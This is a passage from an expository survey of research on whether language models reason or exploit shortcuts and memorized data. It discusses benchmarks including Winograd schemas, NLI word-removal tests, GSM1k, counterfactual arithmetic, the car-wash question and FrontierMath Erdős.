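3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. The answer doesn't follow from what a word can apply to. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. The answer doesn't follow from which words often occur together. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
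6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or uses any other cue that doesn't involve the changed word, will give the same answer to both sentences of a pair, and exactly one of those answers is correct. Its expected score is therefore 50%, however common its cue is in ordinary English. The pairs don't rule out cues that involve the changed word, such as the link between "racecar" and "fast", so Levesque also needed the fourth and fifth criteria.

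For several years, programs did badly. The best of six systems at the only competition, held in 2016, scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. In 2018, a rule-based system reached 57.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. With large pre-trained language models, the best score rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People have scored about 92% on most versions of the test.

The 90.1% came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training on a new dataset called WinoGrande. Its creators wanted a larger and harder test, so they had crowd workers write about 44,000 items and then filtered them with a procedure called AfLite:

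1. A version of RoBERTa turns each item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, try to predict the answers from these numbers.
3. The procedure removes items that more than 75% of the classifiers get right, up to a fixed number per round.
4. The process repeats with the remaining items.

If a simple classifier can find the answer, the item probably contains a statistical cue. For example, "advanced" rock climbing is associated with being strong rather than weak. The filter left 12,282 items.

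The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, and by Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner. Without the partner, a cue unrelated to the changed word is no longer guaranteed to fail half the time. Some items also broke Levesque's rules more directly. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By 2021, a system called UNICORN had scored about 91% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

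Kocijan and colleagues accept that AI had defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge but deny that this showed commonsense reasoning. Part of their explanation is that 37 of the 273 standard sentences were flawed because simple associations could solve them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something has to be "repaired", a word people use much more often about roofs than about trees. But these items can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57%.

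Subtler cues could explain more of the models' correct answers. The original test of the fifth criterion compared numbers of Google results, which is crude next to what a language model learns from billions of sentences. Kocijan and colleagues also cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the models' success to lenient scoring, remaining cues in the data and knowledge leaking from the training text. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly.

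A deeper problem was the assumption that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, any successful program must do the same. A program trained on pronoun questions might learn that large things don't fit into small containers but be unable to use this fact to pack a suitcase. Models of the time also often failed to pick the correct explanation for their right answers. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a February 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would produce clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise compares the challenge to the Turing test, which also has weaknesses that a system can exploit without having the intelligence being tested.

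These conclusions concern models up to about 2022. They don't prove that those models lacked understanding, only that the scores hadn't shown it.

### Grammatical patterns

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a shortcut based on grammatical templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech, rather than on particular words. If questions about countries often have the same template, a model might learn to answer with a country whenever it sees that template. In the paper's main example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar grammatical pattern.

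In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, its own template. They then tested the models with several changes to the wording, both in the usual template and in one borrowed from another kind of fact.

| Wording | Accuracy with the usual template | Accuracy with a borrowed template |
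|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The model did equally well with synonyms and antonyms, although antonyms change the meaning. Memorization of pairs such as Paris and France can't explain the results by itself, since it would have worked with any template, and the model scored only 13% with random words. That low score also shows that its answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" wasn't typical.

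The experiment's design also encouraged the models to use the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving hints. This left the template as almost the only clue, apart from the subject itself, to whether the model should name a country, an occupation or a genre. The results show that models can learn to rely on grammar in this way, but not how often ordinary training leads them to do so.

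To test this in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used templates from a public training dataset. One task was to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. After the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o was 69% accurate in familiar templates and 36% accurate in unfamiliar ones. They couldn't see which templates a model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered it correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model will tend to do worse on near-copies of questions it has already got wrong, whatever the reason, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the dataset. They didn't test reasoning models.

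### Newer models with words removed

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer language models on NLI items with whole classes of words removed. Removing the nouns from the earlier premise "Nadia sold her car last spring and now cycles to the office" and the hypothesis "Nadia never goes to the office" leaves "sold her last and now cycles to the" and "never goes to the". A person would struggle to judge this pair, but a model could still use "never" as a cue.

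They compared MNLI with ANLI, a 2020 dataset for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. ANLI has three rounds and fewer easy cues than MNLI. They also included a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison.

To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here, s_clean is the accuracy on the original items, s_pert is the accuracy after the change, and c is the chance level. An R of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on the original MNLI items and had an R of 56 without nouns. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so its accuracy without nouns was about

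33.3 + 0.56 × (81.5 − 33.3) ≈ 60%.

If GPT-4o either solves an item or guesses at random, these scores mean it solved about 72% of the original items and 40% of those without nouns.

### Correcting for answer bias

Removing words can also make a model favour one answer. GPT-4o gave its most common answer on 38% of the original MNLI items, and on 65% when the nouns were removed. The model may still have had useful information about which items were more likely to be contradictions, but its preference for another label hid it.

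Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by "centring" the scores a model gives to the possible answers. For each kind of change, they calculated each answer's average score over all the items, subtracted that average from the answer's score on each item, and then chose the answer with the highest result.

| Answer | Score on this item | Average score over all items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
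| Entailment | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Contradiction | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |

The correction changes the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", because this item's score for "contradiction" is unusually high. The method doesn't use the correct answers, but it suits datasets such as MNLI, where the labels are about equally common. If most items were neutral, a general preference for "neutral" would be partly justified.

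Centring reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, and centring raised its R from 22 to 49.

### The gap between MNLI and ANLI

| System | MNLI, original accuracy | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, original accuracy | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
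| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. The 36% figure is probably too low, because it comes from Mistral Large 3, which doesn't provide the scores needed to correct for answer bias.

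Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model tested, was the exception. It did better on the original ANLI items than on MNLI and kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Reasoning may have made it less dependent on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tested it on 400 items per task and couldn't correct for answer bias or switch its reasoning off for comparison.

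### Checking for memorization

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might have recognized its items even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

The researchers first hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On tasks with two sentences, the model guessed the exact word 43–70% of the time. Some of these guesses may reflect copying rather than memorization, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

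Next, they checked how much probability models assigned to the least likely tokens in each item, since training on a text should make its unusual words more probable to the model. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were highest for texts from the first two rounds of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

Finally, they used infini-gram to search OLMo's public training data for 13-token sequences from the items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of those in MNLI. Models coped worse on ANLI, though they should have coped better if familiarity with the text explained the results. Matches for long hypotheses were rare in both datasets.

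The researchers then compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of change, only 7 showed a statistically reliable difference, and the differences went in both directions. About 4 would be expected by chance.

These checks have gaps. The search covered the training data of OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and could only find exact copies. Finding a premise there also doesn't mean that the model saw the hypothesis and its label. Models with secret training data may still have memorized MNLI.

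### Evidence for shortcuts

To test for shortcuts directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide MNLI into easy and hard items, as researchers had done in 2018. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the model lost more on the easy items. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal.

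The hosted models, available to the researchers only through a provider, mostly didn't show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns. The hosted models may have used cues that the simple classifier missed, such as word overlap.

A model that answers correctly without the evidence isn't always using shortcuts. On 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage. The researchers found no useful cues in the wording of the questions, so the models were probably using biomedical information learned in training.

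The best evidence on shortcuts comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen, because the premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items, and for another 148 they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

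| Items | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Written in MNLI's style | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Written without its cues | 37–57 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed from the text, all eight models, including Grok 4.7, kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the items without cues. Memorization can't explain either result, because the items were new. Reliance on shortcuts would produce both results, since many of MNLI's cues are function words such as "not", which remain when nouns are removed but disappear when only nouns and verbs are left.

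With about 150 items in each style, the difference between two values of R has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so small differences, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 53 against 49 without nouns, could easily be chance. Qwen3.8-27B's 72 against 47 is much less likely to be. The two styles also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one volunteer's label. All the items were in English, and the researchers used a single prompt for each task.

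With nothing removed, the models scored 93–98% on the items written without cues. These items were fairly easy, but the models evidently didn't need MNLI's shortcuts to answer them. So a model that uses a shortcut when one is available may still be able to draw the inference without it.

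## Questions unlike those in the training data

A question is novel in content for a model if neither the question nor a close copy of it was in the model's training data. Novelty is different from difficulty. A question asking for the sum of two random 30-digit numbers is almost certainly novel but fairly easy to work out, while a famous theorem may be very hard to prove and still appear with its proof on hundreds of web pages.

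A question can be novel in at least three ways.

- It may be a new item of a familiar type, such as a freshly written arithmetic word problem.
- It may set a familiar task under changed rules, such as addition in a number system that has no digit 9.
- It may be a question nobody has asked. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, gives the example "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?"

Memorized answers don't help with any of these three kinds of question. Shortcuts often still work on new items of a familiar type, so the other two kinds are harder tests.

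### New problems of a familiar type

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen its word problems during training. To find out how much this inflates scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit when he sells them. He needs to make $24 / 6 = $4 per share, so he must sell each one for $44.

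People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. The researchers began with 2,108 problems and had a second person solve each one without seeing the intended answer. They dropped any problem on which the two answers differed, and removed others after an audit or to keep the answers similar in size to those in GSM8K.

Scores could drop because the new problems were harder, so the researchers compared the two sets in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

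The researchers tested models between April and July 2024. The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But models with large gaps could still solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on GSM1k, but it solved more than half of the problems.

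The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorized answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone.

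GSM1k provides little evidence about newer models. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and Scale AI, which created GSM1k, had promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest, after which developers could train on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new NLI items are better evidence about current models, which correctly answered nearly all the items written without MNLI's cues. For strong models, novelty seems to matter little when an item is easy and of a familiar type.

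### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

that turns an input x into an answer y under a set of conditions w. A new word problem changes x and leaves w alone. The researchers changed w, for example from addition in base 10 to addition in base 9, and kept the general procedure the same. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well under both sets of conditions, provided they are equally hard.

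In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 62:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9². A model that ignored the instruction would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

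A model might also fail because it didn't understand the instruction, so the researchers added a simpler question about each changed rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 hasn't understood the rule.

The study's 11 tasks also included running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, finding the subject of a sentence in English with a different word order, placing chords on a guitar with altered tuning, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. GPT-4 did worse on the changed tasks even when told to write out its steps.

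These results fit the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe. One such mechanism, in Claude, finds only the last digit of a sum. A stored link from 7 and 2 to a final 9 gives the right digit in base 10 but the wrong one in base 9, whereas carrying works in any base as long as the model carries at the right point.

A drop in performance when the rules change doesn't prove that a model lacks the general procedure. People who grew up with base 10 would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, even if they understood it perfectly. Base 9 isn't entirely new to a model either, since plenty of textbooks explain it. The test compares common conditions with rare ones, and it shows that the models of 2023 depended heavily on practice with the common ones.

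### Languages in disguise

In linguistics olympiads, contestants see a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar and translate new sentences. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes LingOly, a benchmark of 1,133 problems from 90 UK olympiad puzzles. Most of the languages are rare or extinct, but some, such as Italian, are common enough for a model to translate from memory.

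LingOly-TOO, a newer version by Khouja and colleagues, prevents this by disguising the languages. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that experts designed rules for changing the spelling so that the language looks new but the logic of the solution stays the same. An invented puzzle shows how this works.

| English | Spanish | Disguised Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| cat | gato | kedu |
| cats | gatos | kedun |
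| book | libro | maflu |
| books | ? | ? |

Anyone who knows Spanish can fill in "libros" without looking at the other rows. In the disguised version, the solver has to notice that the plural adds an "n" and answer "maflun". Researchers can disguise one puzzle in many ways, so they can also replace a version that leaks into training data.

Khouja and colleagues report that the best reasoning models they tested scored around 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the disguised ones. The models were therefore using what they knew about some of the languages, but they kept most of their score without it. Part of the loss may come from the strange spelling, because a program splits unfamiliar words into unusual tokens. At 0.48, the models also failed to solve many of the disguised problems, even though both versions contain all the information needed to solve them.

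### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, who had led the HANS study, and new colleagues argue that models do worse on rare versions of a task, even when the steps are the same, because of how they learn. Training rewards a language model for predicting likely text, so McCoy's group expected accuracy to depend on how probable the task, the input and the output are, even when probability has nothing to do with the right answer.

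Simple ciphers make good tests because their rules are exact. Rot-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". Rot-2 moves each letter two places, so "cat" becomes "ecv". The same few lines of code could decode both. But models were much better at rot-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers and punchlines, than at rot-2, which hardly anyone uses.

The probability of the output had a large effect too. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this:

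P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

Suppose the model is a little unsure of its decoding. Based on the letters alone, "She fed the cab" is 10 times as likely as "She fed the cat", but in ordinary English "cat" is 100 times as likely as "cab". Combined, these make "cat" 10 times as likely, so the model writes "cat" and gets the message wrong. Relying on ordinary English in this way helps when a text has a typing error. An exact decoder is certain of the letters, so the probability of the sentence would not affect its output.

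In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare versions of tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still less accurate on unlikely examples than on likely ones, and it wrote longer chains of thought for them. Writing out steps seems to let a model carry out a procedure it can't do reliably in a single step, although each written step is still a prediction.

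McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all, and they don't conclude that language models are simply bad at these tasks.

### When the familiar method no longer works

Novelty is harder to notice when a question looks like one in the model's training data. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests this with problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers wrote two altered versions of each problem. The original solution method still works after a simple perturbation but fails after a hard one, even though the hard perturbation changes only a little of the text.

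For example, an invented problem might be to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Adding these totals counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

| Version | Question | Subtracting multiples of the product | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Divisible by 3 or 5, up to 100 | 47 | 47 |
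| Simple perturbation | Divisible by 3 or 7, up to 100 | 43 | 43 |
| Hard perturbation | Divisible by 4 or 6, up to 100 | 37 | 33 |

In the last row, the numbers counted twice are the multiples of 12, not of 24 (4 × 6). A student who learned the method without knowing why it works would get the first two rows right and the last one wrong.

OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points on the hard perturbations, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. The researchers found that models sometimes applied a learned method without checking whether it still fitted the problem. This can't explain the whole drop, because the changed problems also tend to need more advanced mathematics. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

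### The car-wash question

In February 2026, many models got a much easier question wrong. A social media user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a place 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. People often ask whether to walk or drive a short distance, and walking is usually good advice. Here the car has to be at the car wash, which is too obvious for anyone to mention.

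In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. With no extra instructions, the model never said to drive. When the prompt included details such as the car's model and where it was parked, the model said to drive 30% of the time. This rose to 85% with a prompt that made the model set out the situation, task, action and result in order, presumably because it had to state the goal before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that this kind of prompt worked 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0–30% of the time inside a longer prompt like those companies use in their products.

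These studies used only one question, and a model can answer "drive" without taking into account where the car is. It may have learned that driving is the safe answer to questions like this. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding a question about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, which a model that always answers "drive" gets wrong.

The CORE-100 benchmark contains 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a hidden constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Human raters judged every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the edit reversed the raters' preference.

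Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it does so when the constraint has gone. The model's selectivity and its accuracy over both versions are

S = p_A − p_R

accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always chooses the cautious action has p_A = p_R = 1. It scores 100% if researchers ask only the questions where the constraint applies, but its selectivity is 0 and its accuracy over the pairs is 50%.

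| System | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93% |

All ten models in the study were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. The best did about as well as the human raters, though the raters' score is inflated because their judgements were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

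The models still had trouble with questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action on these questions 73% of the time when the constraint applied, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

### How distance affects the answer

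Li and colleagues also examined seven models whose weights are public, so they could read the probability of each answer directly. They calculated the score

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

for distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score means that the model prefers walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

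If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the scores for the car wash rose and fell with distance in much the same way as those for the coffee shop, but were lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ, with δ < 0

Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly said to drive at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, which makes walking about 71% likely if the only options are to walk or drive. Its δ of −2.5 would lower the score for a car wash at that distance to about −1.6, making walking about 17% likely.

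These models weighed the car's location against the short distance, much as Watson treated the category "U.S. Cities" as one weak clue among many. But the test made the models answer immediately, so it doesn't show how they would have answered after a chain of thought.

Telling models to think harder did not reliably help. On CORE-100, the researchers tried three general prompts on four models, including one to think step by step and one to list the necessary conditions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and by just 4 points. Another prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most obvious thing in the question was missing, made DeepSeek R1 far more likely to infer constraints that weren't there. Jo's 85% might therefore include some answers from a model that had merely become more cautious. That is less likely for the follow-up's 100 correct answers, since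 all of them mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

### Knowing the fact and failing to use it

The models surely have the information that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for other cases in which models fail to use information they have. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests involving plans that can't work. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to do a calculation.

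Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time, and eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. The researchers took the cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models could usually supply it. This resembles a recall failure, except that here the models retrieve the fact when asked a plainer question.

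These percentages are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers tested each request on a strong reasoning model, rewrote those it handled too well, and kept the ones that made it fail. They also counted an answer as a failure if it pointed out the problem but still did the calculation, which GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests. Such an answer is more useful to the user than the calculation alone.

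### Questions nobody has asked

Levesque asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, which is an easy question for a person who knows what a steeplechase is. Crocodiles have short legs and the course has high hedges, so the answer is no. Presumably nobody had written this down before Levesque asked, so a system would have to combine facts about crocodiles with facts about the race.

A system can also get the right answer by assuming that crocodiles can't run steeplechases if it finds no mention of them doing so. As Levesque points out, this trick fails for gazelles, which could probably clear the hedges although nobody enters them in races. The original question is no longer a good test, since his paper and many discussions of it are now online. A tester would have to ask about other animals and other sports, and include some questions where the answer is yes.

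Many people have asked about the open problems in mathematics, unlike the crocodile question. These problems are also much harder, and there is usually a large literature about related ones. But nobody has published an answer to them, so a model has no stored answer to repeat, just as with the crocodile question.

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 such problems, posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. The main condition was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

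A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a separate program checks the result. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the problems Astra solved, number 126, is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and the count is three. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that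 it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, the two bounds are about 14 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Further attempts make it unlikely that Astra's lead of two solutions to none, on only 68 problems, was luck. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved problem 126 in all four of its attempts and problem 74, the other one it solved in the main run, in all six. With larger budgets and different setups, it also solved three more problems at least once, but 172 attempts covering most of the remaining problems all failed. Success on this benchmark therefore depends greatly on the problem. The extra attempts brought the total computing cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run.

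The scores may understate what the models can do, since a model might find a proof but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The smaller result from the main run is still useful because Epoch AI fixed the problems and the budget in advance and reported every failure.

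### Could recall explain the proofs?

A model that solves one of the 68 problems is very unlikely to be simply recalling a finished proof. No solution to any of them was known in August 2026, and none of the models that Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions in the literature, and Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. The same mistake is less likely with the benchmark's 68 problems, because mathematicians have studied most of them intensively for decades.

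Astra's repeated solutions are also evidence against memorization. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its four proofs of problem 126 contain three different arguments, which show that the count grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2), depending on the argument. Its six disproofs of problem 74 also seem to contain three different arguments. A model reciting one memorized proof would probably give the same argument each time.

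Astra's proofs must draw on techniques from its training data, as human proofs draw on what mathematicians have read. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum from copying a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way. The proof of one of the further problems, number 548, is surprisingly short, and a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a known method. Mathematicians have not yet studied the five proofs closely enough to say how much in them is new.

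Speed also helped. Astra worked for 15 or 16 hours on each of the two problems it solved in the main run, and it could test its work in Lean along the way. But a checker only rejects bad steps. If a proof had just 50 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try blindly, so Astra must have had some way of telling which ideas were promising.

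This is strong evidence that a current model can sometimes work out an answer that nobody has written down. But it comes from a field where the problem statement includes everything that matters and a program can check the work. The car-wash question depends on a fact that the user leaves out, and neither of the larger studies of such questions tested Astra.

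## Unusual wording, grammar and spelling

An ordinary question can be worded or spelled unusually. A paraphrase or a typing error should not change the answer. Other sentences use common words and correct grammar, but their structure makes it hard to work out who did what.

### Same meaning, different words

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested 23 models on rewritten versions of three benchmarks, MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD is a reading test whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA consists of open questions about medical cases. The language model Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the items in two ways, once with synonyms and once with the same words but different grammar, for example by making an active sentence passive.

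| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with rearranged grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language. But some of the MMLU rewrites removed technical terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. The researchers had told Llama to preserve such terms, but they report no human check that it did. The SQuAD result is better evidence, because the rewriting left the answer phrase in the passage unchanged.

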